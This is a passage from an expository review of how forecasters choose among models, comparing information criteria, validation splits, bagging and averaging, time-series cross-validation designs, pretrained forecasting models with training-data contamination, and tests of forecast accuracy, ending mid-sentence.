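Including every predictor does better on average than any of the three ways of selecting. That result depends on the range of coefficients, −6 to 6, most of which are large enough to be worth estimating. Selection helps more when many candidate predictors are useless.

Hirano and Wright checked the theory with simulated samples of 100 observations. The predictors were independent and normal, and the errors had somewhat heavier tails than a normal distribution. With one, three and twenty predictors, the results were close to the large-sample calculations, though with twenty every procedure did slightly worse than predicted. When the only candidate predictor was useless, the simulated risks were 0.58 for AIC, 0.53 for validation and 0.31 for the strict split, so AIC is not always the best of the three. In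 an earlier draft, they also tried leave-one-out cross-validation and found its results very close to AIC's, as Stone's equivalence result suggests.

### Averaging over simulated noise

Since *U* contains no information about the coefficients, a forecaster can replace the one path that the data happened to follow with an average over many possible paths. Hirano and Wright call this Rao–Blackwellization, after the theorem that justifies it. For the strict split with one predictor, the steps are:

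1. Estimate *Y* from the full sample.
2. Draw a value of *D* from the standard normal distribution, and form artificial half-sample estimates *Y* + *D* and *Y* − *D*.
3. Apply the usual rule, using *Y* − *D* as the coefficient if |*Y* + *D*| > 2 and zero otherwise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times (Hirano and Wright use 100 draws) and average the results.

With unlimited draws, the average has the closed form

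$$Y\left[1-\Phi(2-Y)+\Phi(-2-Y)\right]-\phi(2-Y)+\phi(2+Y),$$

where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. For several predictors, or for validation selection, the forecaster simulates whole bridges instead of single values of *D*. The simulation needs an estimate of how strongly the noise varies and how it persists over time, but it does not resample the data, so it also suits series whose months are dependent.

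To see why the average does better, let *S* be the strict split's estimate. Its expected squared error separates into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}(S-b)^2 = \mathbb{E}\left(\mathbb{E}[S\mid Y]-b\right)^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\text{Var}(S\mid Y).$$

The last term is the variation due to *D* alone, and averaging removes it. This term accounts for 0.22 of the strict split's risk of 0.31 at *b* = 0, and 0.69 of 3.00 at *b* = 2. In large samples, averaging never raises the risk under any convex loss, whatever the coefficients. It does not change the risk of AIC, which has no variation due to *D*.

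The averaged strict split can still give a coefficient with the opposite sign to the full-sample estimate. If *Y* is 1, for example, the formula gives −0.08. The two artificial halves must average to *Y*, so if the first half is strong enough to select the predictor, the second half is weak or negative.

### Bagging

Bagging averages forecasts made from many resampled versions of the data. From 120 months of data, the forecaster draws 120 pairs of predictors and outcome at random with replacement, so some months appear several times and others not at all. The forecaster then selects and estimates a model on this sample, makes a forecast, and starts again with a new sample.

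Averaging over resamples also removes the dependence on *U*, but it changes more than Rao–Blackwellization does. Each resample has its own full-sample estimate, which varies around *Y*, and the estimates from its two halves vary independently. So for the strict split, the averaged estimate is *Y* × *p*(*Y*), the full-sample estimate multiplied by the probability that a resample would select the predictor. A full-sample estimate of 2 becomes 1.00, and 4 becomes 3.69.

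Bagging smooths AIC in a similar way. Without bagging, AIC sets an estimate of 1.40 to zero and leaves an estimate of 1.42 unchanged. With bagging, an estimate of 1 becomes 0.69 and an estimate of 2 becomes 1.78. The next table gives the risks that Hirano and Wright's formulas imply for one predictor.

| Procedure | *b* = 0 | *b* = 2 | *b* = 4 | Very large *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 0.57 | 1.64 | 1.04 | 1 |
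| AIC with bagging | 0.65 | 1.16 | 1.09 | 1 |
| Strict split | 0.31 | 3.00 | 3.10 | 2 |
| Strict split with Rao–Blackwellization | 0.09 | 2.30 | 1.92 | 1 |
| Strict split with bagging | 0.19 | 1.58 | 1.76 | 1 |

Both remedies improve the strict split at every value shown, and neither is always better than the other. But bagging is not guaranteed to help in general. It makes AIC worse when the predictor is useless, because AIC will sometimes select the predictor in a resample after rejecting it in the original data. The 2017 supplement also includes cases in which bagging fails to improve validation selection for every value of the coefficients, while Rao–Blackwellization improves it in all the cases examined.

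Averaging also helps in other procedures. Ritzwoller and Romano average over random divisions of the data and add more until the remaining variation falls below a limit the analyst sets. The analyst also chooses the approximate probability that a second run on the same data would differ by more than a stated amount. In Bayesian statistics, *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (2020) studies the choice between two models that are equally close to the truth. Even in very large samples, the ordinary posterior can put almost all its probability on one of them by chance, and bagging makes this much less likely.

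### When the strict split becomes the best method

When the predictors are unrelated to one another, each one passes or fails independently, so the risks in the table add up. The ranking therefore depends on the mix of useless and useful candidates. Compared with plain AIC, the bagged strict split lowers the risk by 0.57 − 0.19 = 0.38 for each useless candidate. It raises the risk by at most about 0.80 for each useful one, when *b* is near 3.5. Two useless candidates lower the risk by 0.76, which doesn't quite offset the largest increase from one useful predictor, but three lower it by 1.14, which does.

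Hirano and Wright find the same threshold numerically. If only one predictor matters and there are four or more candidates, the strict split with either remedy has lower risk than AIC for every value of that predictor's coefficient. Their 2015 draft put the threshold at five. Validation selection with Rao–Blackwellization has lower risk than AIC once there are three candidates. If two predictors matter, it takes more useless candidates for the strict split to have lower risk than AIC.

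The electricity example has eleven candidates, ten of them useless, so it strongly favours the averaged strict split. Under the same assumptions as before, with independent months and unrelated predictors, the expected excess errors as a share of the noise variance are:

| Procedure | Strong relevant predictor | Weak relevant predictor (*b* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 0.064 | 0.067 |
| AIC with bagging | 0.071 | 0.073 |
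| Strict split | 0.060 | 0.074 |
| Strict split with Rao–Blackwellization | 0.024 | 0.038 |
| Strict split with bagging | 0.033 | 0.041 |

Faraway's SAFE, at 0.047 and 0.062, falls between the averaged strict splits and AIC. The averaged procedures do well here partly because they shrink doubtful coefficients heavily towards zero, which helps when ten of the eleven candidates are useless. If most of the eleven had coefficients of around three standard errors, the same shrinkage would do harm and AIC would be better.

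A forecaster can also shrink coefficients without splitting the data. In the supplement, the lasso has low risk for many values of *b* and performs much like validation selection with bagging, except that its risk is higher when *b* is large. In the 2015 draft, combining the forecasts of several models, with more weight on those that fit better, generally did better than selecting one model. Once the noise in the weights was also averaged out, no weighting method was clearly best.

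### What averaging gives up

Validation can reproduce the information a forecaster had at each date. Statistical agencies often revise figures such as industrial output months after first publishing them. A forecaster with the old releases can test a model for March using only the figures available that March, which shows how well it forecasts from preliminary data. Hirano and Wright note that both remedies, bagging and simulated bridges, remove this feature. The first mixes months from different dates, and the second replaces the historical sequence with artificial ones.

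The forecaster also no longer has a single selected model. After averaging, the strict split gives nearly every candidate some weight, which makes the forecast harder to explain. With time series, ordinary bagging also breaks the dependence between neighbouring months because it draws months one at a time. Hirano and Wright's theory of bagging covers only regressions with independent errors.

### Why Faraway's verdict differs

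Hirano and Wright find that the conventional strict split usually gives the worst forecasts of the three, while Faraway prefers splitting when reusing the data does a lot of harm. They differ in large part because Hirano and Wright measure the squared error of a point forecast, while Faraway uses the log score, which also penalizes overconfidence.

Suppose the forecast distribution is normal with stated variance *s*², and the forecast's actual expected squared error is *v*. Its expected log score, where lower is better, is

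$$\frac12\log(2\pi s^2)+\frac{v}{2s^2}.$$

Squared error measures only *v*. The log score also depends on *s*², which tends to be too small when the same data are used to select and estimate the model. If the stated variance is too low by a small fraction δ, the score rises by about δ²/4. The increase is only 0.003 when the variance is 10 percent too low, but 0.15 when it is half the correct size and 0.81 when it is a quarter.

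Overconfidence therefore has little effect on the log score unless it is severe. In the electricity example, the model selected by AIC understates the variance of its forecast errors by about 7 percent, which adds roughly 0.001 to the log score, while its excess squared error adds about 0.03. With a fixed list of candidates, the understatement shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* and its effect on the score in proportion to 1/*n*², so squared error and the log score rank the procedures the same way in large samples.

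Faraway's case for splitting is therefore strongest for small samples and open-ended searches. Hirano and Wright's theory covers neither, because it assumes a large sample and a fixed list of candidates.

### Inoue and Kilian's case for in-sample selection

An earlier argument against validation makes the opposite assumption about coefficients. In *On the Selection of Forecasting Models*, Inoue and Kilian (2003) hold them fixed as the sample grows, so that one candidate is best and can eventually be identified from the data. They show that, in a stationary series, suitable information criteria select this model with probability approaching one. Validation still has a positive probability of selecting a model that is too large, however long the series, and this raises forecast error in finite samples.

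AIC is not suitable in this sense, because it always has some chance of keeping a useless predictor. AIC's penalty is 2 per coefficient, while the Schwarz criterion (BIC) uses log *n*. With 120 observations, BIC keeps a predictor only if its estimated coefficient is more than 2.19 standard errors from zero, compared with 1.41 for AIC.

A method that eventually finds the right model may still forecast badly before then. Hirano and Wright show that if the coefficients shrink at the rate 1/√*n*, BIC discards every predictor in large samples, since its penalty keeps growing while the evidence does not. With 120 observations, its normalised risk for one predictor is 0.19 at *b* = 0, 2.80 at *b* = 2 and 1.38 at *b* = 4. BIC beats AIC when the predictor is useless but does much worse when the predictor is weak but real. Both theories favour in-sample selection over ordinary validation, but with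 different penalties. The choice of penalty depends on whether the forecaster expects many weak predictors or a few strong ones.

### How the window changes the result

Ten years later, Inoue, Rossi and Jin (2013) qualified the case against validation in *Consistent Model Selection*. They studied two nested models, where the smaller is the larger with some coefficients set to zero. The forecaster fits both to a rolling window of *W* observations and compares their errors over the other *n* − *W*. They showed that the earlier result depends on *W* being a fixed share of the sample. If *W* grows more slowly than *n*, but at least as fast as √*n*, validation also selects the right model with a probability that approaches one.

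A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the larger model has one extra predictor, and it is useless. Estimating its coefficient from *W* observations raises the expected squared error of each forecast by about 1/*W*, so over the whole validation period the larger model should lose by about (*n* − *W*)/*W*. Chance variation in that total has a standard deviation of about 2√((*n* − *W*)/*W*). The ratio of the two is

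$$\frac12\sqrt{\frac{n-W}{W}}.$$

If the window is always half the sample, this ratio stays at 0.5 and more data never makes the choice more reliable. If the window becomes a smaller and smaller share of the sample, the ratio grows without limit.

In their simulations with a useless extra predictor, windows of 80, 50 and 20 percent of the sample led to the correct choice about 67, 81 and 94 percent of the time with 100 observations. With 1,000 observations, the rates were almost the same, at 70, 82 and 94 percent. With a window of *n*<sup>3/4</sup>, the rate rose from 89 percent in the smaller sample to 96 percent in the larger one. The Schwarz criterion did better at both sample sizes, with rates of 96 and 99 percent.

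A window can also be too short. When the extra predictor had a true coefficient of 0.25, validation with a window of 10 observations selected it 22 percent of the time in samples of 100 but less than 1 percent in samples of 1,000. Ten observations were too few to estimate the coefficient well, and the longer validation period only made it clearer that the resulting forecasts were poor.

Inoue and colleagues do not recommend using the short window for the final forecast. If the coefficients are constant, the forecaster should still refit the selected model on the full sample. Their proofs also assume that the larger model is correctly specified, which information criteria do not require.

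### When the relationships change

Validation has a clearer advantage when a predictor's effect changes over time. In another simulation, Inoue and colleagues let a coefficient rise steadily from −0.5 to 0.5. Its average over the sample was zero, so the predictor appeared useless in a regression on all the data. The Schwarz criterion selected the predictor 5 percent of the time with 100 observations and 1 percent with 1,000. Validation with a rolling window of *n*<sup>2/3</sup> observations selected it 49 percent of the time in the smaller samples and practically always in the larger ones. The design suits rolling windows unusually well, because the negative and positive halves of the coefficient's path cancel exactly over the full sample.

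Validation is not always the better choice when coefficients change. Inoue and Kilian had already shown that if the forecaster ignores structural change, both validation and information criteria may select a model with a higher forecast error than the best candidate. *Variable Selection in High Dimensional Linear Regressions with Parameter Instability* (2023) argues for selecting predictors from all observations with equal weight, even when coefficients change. It recommends giving recent observations more weight only when estimating the chosen model and forecasting. This approach uses all of a limited record for selection, but it would miss a predictor whose effects cancel over the sample.

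Hirano and Wright simulated a less extreme case, in which the coefficient of a single predictor drifts at random but the forecaster treats it as constant. With 100 observations and a drift of about two standard errors over the whole sample, the normalised risks were 2.4 for AIC, 2.2 for validation and 3.2 for the strict split. The strict split had the highest risk even though it estimates the coefficient from the most recent half of the data. Bagging narrowed the gaps, lowering the risks to 2.1, 2.1 and 2.4 respectively.

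The forecaster may also want to choose how much old data to use. In *Analyzing Cross-Validation for Forecasting with Structural Instability* (2018), Hirano and Wright analyse this choice with the same kind of large-sample theory. Suppose one coefficient shifts once, by μ full-sample standard errors, after a fraction *c* of the sample. If the forecaster discards the first fraction η of the data, the normalised risk with unit noise variance is

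$$\mu^2\left[\max\left(0,\frac{c-\eta}{1-\eta}\right)\right]^2+\frac{1}{1-\eta}.$$

The first term is the bias from keeping data that predate the shift, and the second is the added risk from using a smaller sample. For a shift of one standard error halfway through, using all the data gives a risk of 1.25 and using only the later half gives 2. For a shift of three standard errors, the risks are 3.25 and 2. When the shift is small, a forecaster may do better by keeping the data from before it, even if its date is known.

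In practice the forecaster knows neither the size nor the date of the shift. One option is to hold back the last part of the sample and choose the starting date for the estimation window that gives the best forecasts of it. Hirano and Wright find this criterion noisy too, and the chosen dates scatter widely when change is gradual or comes in several breaks. They again use averaging instead of taking the date with the smallest validation error *C*(*h*). They weight each possible starting date *h* by exp(−*C*(*h*)/2σ̂²), where σ̂² is the estimated noise variance, and start the window at the weighted average date. This gave accurate forecasts in their large-sample calculations and simulations. A forecaster who knows what form the change takes can usually do better by modelling it directly, but ordinary cross-validation can compete when the model of the change is wrong.

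## How well validation picks the best forecasting model in practice

Large-sample theory covers the choice among a few regressions. But many forecasters choose among dozens of models, including machine-learning methods with no simple formula for their error, and they usually rely on validation. Several studies have measured how often validation picks the best model for real series, and how much accuracy forecasters lose when it doesn't.

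### Ways to validate on a time series

The simplest design is to hold back a single final block, such as months 97–120 of the electricity record. This requires only one fit per model, but the choice depends entirely on those 24 months.

Forecasting from successive dates compares models over more of the record. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey, calls this time-series cross-validation. To save computation, forecasters often move forward a block at a time instead of a month at a time. Some discard the first few rounds because the training samples are very short.

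Blocked cross-validation divides the record into blocks of consecutive observations, withholds each block in turn, and fits the models to all the others. Every round has a large training sample, but in most rounds that sample includes data from after the validation period. Forecasters can drop a few months of data on either side of the withheld block so that the training and validation data resemble each other less.

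The table shows how each design might divide the 120 months. The separate blocks in the last row follow *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues, 2026), a study of fuel use on a Canadian icebreaker.

| Design | Training months | Validation months |
|---|---|---|
| Single final block | 1–96 | 97–120 |
| Expanding blocks | 1–12, then 1–24, and so on up to 1–108 | the next 12 each time |
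| Sliding blocks | 1–12, then 13–24, and so on up to 97–108 | the next 12 each time |
| Blocked cross-validation | the 96 months outside the withheld block | five blocks of 24 |
| Separate blocks | the first 36 months of each 40-month block | the last 4 months of each block |

### When ordinary cross-validation is legitimate

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) show in *A note on the validity of cross-validation* that ordinary cross-validation, with its random folds, is still valid for purely autoregressive models as long as the models' errors are uncorrelated. Such models predict a series only from its own past values.

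To see why this condition matters, let *u<sub>t</sub>* be the error that the model would make in month *t* with its best possible coefficients. Let *a<sub>t</sub>* be the amount by which estimating the coefficients from the other months changes the forecast. The expected squared error in a withheld month is then

$$\mathbb{E}(u_t-a_t)^2=\mathbb{E}(u_t^2)+\mathbb{E}(a_t^2)-2\,\mathbb{E}(u_t a_t).$$

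A real forecast has the first two terms but not the last, because its training data contain no information about the new month's error. In cross-validation, *a<sub>t</sub>* depends on the errors in the training months, some of which are next to month *t*. If past data cannot predict any of these errors, the last term is close to zero. The withheld value also appears as a predictor in later training rows, but there it multiplies errors unrelated to it, so the effects roughly cancel on average.

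If the model omits something persistent, errors in neighbouring months resemble each other. The estimated coefficients then partly fit the withheld month's error, so cross-validation understates the model's true forecast error, as Hewamalage and colleagues warn. According to Bergmeir and colleagues, the errors are uncorrelated when the model nests a more appropriate one, for instance because it includes more lags than it needs. *lassopack* (2019), a paper on regression software, therefore describes ordinary cross-validation as usable for autoregressions with too many lags, provided they are not badly wrong in some other way.

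The electricity models also use industrial output and gas prices, so this result does not cover them. For models with correlated errors, *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) suggests leaving a gap around each withheld observation. With a three-month gap on each side, the forecaster would predict month 60 from a model fitted to months 1–56 and 64–120. Some methods cannot use random folds because they work through a series in order and cannot skip the withheld months.

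The icebreaker data show how badly a random split can mislead. Chittamuru and colleagues had about 3.9 million records, taken one second apart, so almost every randomly chosen test record had near-duplicates in the training data. They measured accuracy by *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average outcome, and negative for worse ones. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had a test *R*² of 0.99 with a random split and −0.36 when tested on the last 20 percent of the same records. Ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its coefficients, improved from 0.80 to 0.84. Repeating the random split ten times gave almost identical scores, even though the scores were biased.

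### Selecting variables inside every fold

Cross-validation can also overstate a model's performance if the analyst has already used the full dataset to select predictors. Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, tested this with 80 rows of data and 120 predictors that were pure noise. The test measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.50 for guessing. When Gogas selected predictors once, using all 80 rows, and then cross-validated the model, the AUC was 0.77. When the selection was repeated inside each fold, using only that fold's training rows, the AUC was 0.42. In so small a sample, chance can easily produce a result that far below 0.50.

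With 80 rows, the correlation between a noise predictor and the outcome has a standard error of about 0.11, so the strongest correlation among 120 such predictors will typically be around 0.3 by chance. An analyst who uses all the rows to select the predictor with the strongest correlation chooses it partly because it happens to fit the validation rows. Fitting the coefficients without those rows afterwards does not remove the bias. A reviewer found this fault in an earlier version of Gogas's software.

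The electricity forecaster can safely cross-validate all 2,048 models, because each is fixed in advance. But the forecaster would repeat the mistake by first discarding the predictors with the weakest correlations over the full 120 months and then cross-validating models built from the rest. Any step that uses the data should be done inside the folds, though some steps matter much less than others. In Gogas's tests, filling in missing values and clipping outliers outside the folds changed the scores by 0.03 or less.

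### Missing the best model at little cost

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, compared ten validation designs on 3,111 series, most of them daily. For each series, they used the first 70 percent of the observations to choose among 50 models and the last 30 percent to see which model actually forecast best. The models were variants of eleven methods, including random forests, neural networks and penalized regressions.

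The designs picked the best model in only 7 to 10 percent of series, compared with 2 percent for a random choice. Yet the chosen model was typically only slightly less accurate than the best one. The table gives the median percentage by which its root mean squared error exceeded that of the best model.

| Design | Best model chosen | Median loss, all series | Median loss, under 1,000 observations |
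|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding blocks | 9% | 0.28% | 1.39% |
| Blocked cross-validation | 10% | 0.29% | 1.34% |
| Blocked cross-validation with a gap | 10% | 0.30% | 1.28% |
| Ordinary cross-validation | 9% | 0.32% | 1.30% |
| Sliding blocks | 7% | 0.34% | 1.70% |
| Single final block | 7% | 0.58% | 2.25% |

With 50 candidates, some are almost the same model, such as two random forests that differ only in whether they have 250 or 500 trees. As in the earlier two-model calculation, validation can easily pick the worse of the two, but this barely increases forecast error.

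Although median losses were small, all ten designs led to large losses in some cases, and losses were several times higher in shorter series. Most of the series in the last column still had at least 500 observations, more than four times as many as the electricity record, so a forecaster with 120 months of data may well see larger losses. Sliding blocks did poorly on these shorter series, probably because each fit used only one tenth of the observations available for selection, or 35 to 70 in a series of 500 to 1,000. The single final block was the worst design in both groups.

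### A good estimate of error can lead to a poor choice

To choose well, validation has to rank the models correctly, but it does not have to estimate their errors accurately. The estimated error of model *A* can be written as

$$\hat L(A)=L(A)+c+\varepsilon_A,$$

where *L*(*A*) is its true error, *c* is a bias that all candidates share, and ε<sub>*A*</sub> is a mistake specific to that model. The shared bias makes every estimate wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose two models have true errors of 1.00 and 1.02. Estimates of 1.20 and 1.23 are far too high but favour the right model, while estimates of 1.01 and 1.00 are nearly correct and favour the wrong one.

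Ordinary cross-validation can estimate a model's error poorly and still choose a model well. In an earlier comparison on 174 series, it was the worst design for estimating error. But in the 2021 study, Cerqueira and colleagues found that using it to choose a model raised the median loss by only 0.04 percentage points compared with the best design. That result came from autoregressive models. In the icebreaker data, random division distorted the ranking of models because it favored flexible models much more than linear ones.

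### Choosing one model for many series

Many forecasters now train a single neural network on a collection of series, such as the sales of every product in a shop. They can validate it in two ways. Time-wise validation holds back the latest observations of the series used for training. Series-wise validation trains the network on the history of some series and tests its forecasts of later values of the others.

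In *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026) compared the two approaches on 11 datasets containing 5,776 series, using ten candidate neural network architectures. They tuned each architecture with 20 random settings and kept the last two forecast periods of every series for the final test. In the main experiment, they also withheld 30 percent of the series entirely until that test, to represent new products or customers. In a second experiment, they made every series available from the start.

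They measured error by the MASE, which divides a model's average absolute error by that of a forecast that repeats the value from one season earlier. A lower MASE is better. The table gives their results for time-wise validation and four of the six series-wise designs, averaged over three random seeds.

| Design | Best architecture chosen, new series | Regret, new series | Final MASE, new series | Regret, all series known | Final MASE, all series known |
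|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-wise | 27.3% | 0.034 | 0.883 | 0.012 | 0.849 |
| Series-wise, single split | 36.4% | 0.019 | 0.858 | 0.024 | 0.864 |
| Series-wise, five-fold | 24.2% | 0.044 | 0.877 | 0.022 | 0.861 |
| Series-wise, five random subsets | 30.3% | 0.016 | 0.857 | 0.020 | 0.859 |
| Series-wise, five bootstrap samples | 15.2% | 0.019 | 0.863 | 0.019 | 0.860 |

When new series appeared, the designs picked the best architecture in 15 to 36 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for a random choice. Regret ranged from 0.016 to 0.044, about 2 to 5 percent of the average error. The bootstrap design picked the best architecture less than half as often as the single series-wise split, but both had a regret of 0.019, so its additional mistakes added little error.

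Time-wise validation gave the most accurate estimates of error in this experiment, missing the true MASE by 0.109 on average, compared with 0.120 to 0.141 for the series-wise designs. But the models it chose had the highest final error. Cerqueira and colleagues explain that time-wise validation favours models that extrapolate familiar series well, whereas series-wise validation favours models that also work on unfamiliar ones. When all the series were known in advance, time-wise validation had the lowest regret and the lowest final error.

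The differences between designs are less certain than they may appear in the table. With eleven datasets and three seeds, there are only 33 choices per design, so one choice changes the selection accuracy by three percentage points. Most of the time-wise design's disadvantage also comes from one dataset of 21 weather series. Without it, the final MASE would be 0.859 for time-wise validation and 0.852 for the single series-wise split. The study supports the principle that validation should imitate how the model will be used more strongly than it supports any particular series-wise design.

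### Larger losses from validation

Validation can also lead to a poor choice of model. Gogas took 59 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, each with 150 to 500 observations, and held out the last 20 percent of each for testing. Gogas then used expanding-window cross-validation to choose among ten models for each series, including linear regression, tree-based methods and a neural network. The benchmark was usually a random walk, which forecasts no change from the latest value.

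At one month ahead, the model chosen by validation beat the benchmark in 69 percent of series, and whichever of the ten models did best on the test data beat it in 78 percent. At twelve months ahead, the figures were 36 and 68 percent. The model chosen by validation had an average MASE of 2.21 at that horizon, much worse than the random walk's 1.37. Cross-validation sometimes chose a flexible model, and later values then fell outside the range of its training data. Tree-based models cannot follow a trend beyond that range.

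Most of this loss disappeared when Gogas had the models forecast the change over twelve months instead of the level. The average MASE of the models chosen by validation fell to 1.31, though they still beat the benchmark in only 41 percent of series. The gap between 36 and 68 percent overstates what better validation could achieve, because the 68 percent comes from choosing models with hindsight. In Gogas's simulation of random walks, where no model could truly beat the benchmark, the best of ten still appeared to beat it in 32 percent of datasets.

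In the icebreaker study, Chittamuru and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and varied only the validation design. They tuned XGBoost, which adds together many small decision trees, in three ways, then refitted each version to the same training data and tested it on the same later period. The test *R*² was 0.688 after tuning with an expanding window, 0.330 with separate blocks and −0.004 with blocked cross-validation. The expanding-window design never used the first half of the training record for validation and always held back the last fifth of the growing window.

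The size of this effect is uncertain. Ridge regression received the same penalty under every design, so the three versions of XGBoost can each be compared with it. Based on the study's comparisons with ridge, the best and worst versions differed in mean squared error by about 5,300 (litres per hour)², but the reported test scores imply a difference of about 18,000. The share of predictions within 15 percent of the true value stayed between 65.5 and 67.5 percent. When the models used two measurements of the ship's speed instead of one, the expanding-window version ranked last in the comparisons with ridge. The study therefore shows that validation can change a flexible model substantially, but not that expanding windows are generally best.

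### When relationships change

All these designs assume that the model with the best record will keep forecasting well. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, reviews many cases in economics where that assumption failed. Models that had predicted stock returns well, especially around the oil shocks of the early 1970s, later did worse than forecasting the historical average. The predictors that were useful during the 2007–2009 financial crisis differed from those that were useful in normal times.

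When relationships in the data change over time, recent months are more relevant to the choice of model than older ones. They are also the most useful for estimating the current relationships, but a final validation block withholds them from the candidate models. Refitting the chosen model includes those months, but the choice was still based on models fitted to older data. Blocked cross-validation gives the oldest validation months as much weight as the newest, even though they are less relevant to the choice.

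A longer validation period reduces noise but includes more outdated comparisons. Suppose one model currently has an expected squared error 0.1 lower than another's, and this advantage has grown by 0.002 a month. Its average advantage over the last *m* months is then 0.099 − 0.001*m*. If the monthly loss difference has a standard deviation of 0.8, as in the earlier two-model example, the probability of choosing the wrong model is about

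$$\Phi\left(-\frac{(0.099-0.001m)\sqrt m}{0.8}\right).$$

| Validation months | Wrong choice, constant advantage | Wrong choice, growing advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 27% | 32% |
| 48 | 19% | 33% |
| 96 | 11% | 49% |

When one model's advantage is growing, the best validation period is about 33 months, and a 96-month period picks the better model little more often than a coin toss would. Rossi recommends looking at how relative accuracy changes over time instead of relying on one average. Rossi also warns against testing for breaks in the coefficients as a substitute, because a model's coefficients and its forecasting performance can each change without the other.

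Selecting a model on past data cannot prepare a forecaster for an unforeseen break. Gogas used US unemployment data up to early 2010 to choose among ten models, then tested them on a period that included the jump from 4.4 to 14.8 percent in April 2020. Cross-validation chose linear models at all four horizons, and their root mean squared errors were 9 to 35 percent higher than the random walk's. A tree-based method did 19 percent better than the random walk twelve months ahead, but it had not stood out as the best choice in the training period.

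Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2021), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, simulated breaks of this kind. When the break came after the forecast and the predictors had to be forecast too, the mean squared error was between 54 and 56 whether the model kept a few predictors or all of them. It was only about 1 to 2 when the break affected irrelevant predictors alone. Selection mattered once the break had appeared in the data. If the break affected the relevant predictors, keeping more predictors generally helped, because omitting a relevant one did more harm than including several irrelevant ones.

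### Can pretrained models replace training data?

A forecaster with a short record can also use information from other series. A pretrained forecasting model, or time series foundation model, is a neural network already trained on a large collection of series. The forecaster gives it the history of a new series and receives a forecast without estimating any coefficients, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. The review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points out that the approach is especially useful when the series is too short to estimate a new model well.

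Several comparisons suggest that these models reduce the need for training data. In *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026), zero-shot models beat classical methods fitted to the full training data on 18 of 30 datasets. The review also cites GIFT-Eval, a large benchmark on which all three zero-shot models listed had lower overall error than every statistical or neural baseline.

It is less clear whether forecasters should fine-tune a pretrained model, that is, adjust it to their own data. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* found a median gain of only 0.6 percent from a method that adjusts a small number of parameters. Accuracy improved by more than 5 percent on 3 datasets but worsened by more than 5 percent on 11, and the harm was greatest on short series. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) reports consistent improvements on its datasets. A forecaster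 with a short record should at least compare the fine-tuned model with the original on later data, which again requires setting aside months for validation.

Pretrained models showed no advantage in a test on recent US economic data. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) forecast 101 monthly series for January 2025 to June 2026, using the preceding 240 months. From November 2025 onward, AutoARIMA, which automatically selects and fits a classical model for each series, came first with an average MASE of 0.722. Google's pretrained TimesFM-3 averaged 0.857 and beat only the naive benchmarks. On a few series it continued a recent movement much too far, which raised its average. The test covered a short period and mostly trending series. Its 240-month histories were also twice as long as the electricity record, so pretrained models may still have an advantage on shorter records.

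### Contaminated test data

A zero-shot model needs no training months, so the electricity forecaster could use most of the 120 months to compare it with alternatives. But if the record is public, the model's developers may already have trained it on those months. The comparison would then be unfair, even though the forecaster never fitted anything to them.

In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data behind 22 pretrained models. Only 6 percent of the 401 datasets they identified had never been used to train or fine-tune any of the models. Australian electricity demand, for example, is training data for some models and supposedly unseen test data for others. Renamed and rescaled copies make such overlaps hard to find.

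Meyer and colleagues also describe indirect leakage, which can occur even when the test series is withheld, if a model trains on related series from the same period. For example, a model trained on German share prices during the COVID-19 crisis could use the pattern it learned to "forecast" American share prices for the same months. A forecaster working at the time would not have had that information.

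In *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026) compared how accurately Chronos, a family of pretrained models, forecast rainfall records that were in its training data and records from nearby gauges that were not. Chronos was slightly less accurate on the records it had trained on, because those gauges were harder to predict. After adjusting for difficulty, they estimated that any advantage from having trained on a record was at most about 5 to 6 percent of the model's loss.

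They also added exact copies of some series to the training data and continued training six models. Forecasts of the copied series improved detectably only after 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model, and one model showed no effect even after 320. Chronos's original training probably included each day of the rainfall records only about once, so a small effect is plausible for Chronos, but other models may differ. Two versions of TimesFM also improved on series that appeared in their training data only as near-copies or blends. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which retraining another model, Moirai, without the benchmark's training data worsened its scores on most of the affected datasets.

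Testing on data from after the model's release rules out direct memorization, and comparing all the models on the same new observations is fair even if that period is unusually easy or hard to forecast. But monthly data provide only twelve such observations a year. *MACROCAST* (2026) instead pretrains a network for economic data without using later observations or revisions. It fits econometric models to the figures available at each date and trains the network on artificial series generated from them. This made it possible to test the network at roughly 300 monthly forecast dates between August 1999 and December 2024, using only information available at the time.

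## What a short test period can show, and how the split date changes the answer

Once the electricity forecaster has chosen a model, they can use months 97–120 to check whether it forecasts better than a simpler alternative. But a hypothesis test on only 24 months will miss many real improvements, and a forecaster who tries several models or split dates can find an apparent improvement by chance.

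### Comparing two forecasts

Let *e*<sub>1*t*</sub> and *e*<sub>2*t*</sub> be the errors of two forecasts for month *t*. The loss difference is

$$d_t = e_{1t}^2 - e_{2t}^2,$$

which is positive when the second forecast was better. The Diebold–Mariano test, published in 1995, divides the average loss difference over *m* test months by its standard error:

$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat V/m}}.$$

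If the two forecasts have the same expected loss, this ratio is roughly standard normal. The variance estimate *V̂* must account for correlation over time, especially at long horizons. Twelve-month-ahead forecasts made in January and February cover eleven of the same months, so their errors tend to be correlated. For forecasts *h* months ahead, *V̂* adds twice the covariances between loss differences up to *h* − 1 months apart.

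Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a small-sample correction in 1997, which multiplies the statistic by

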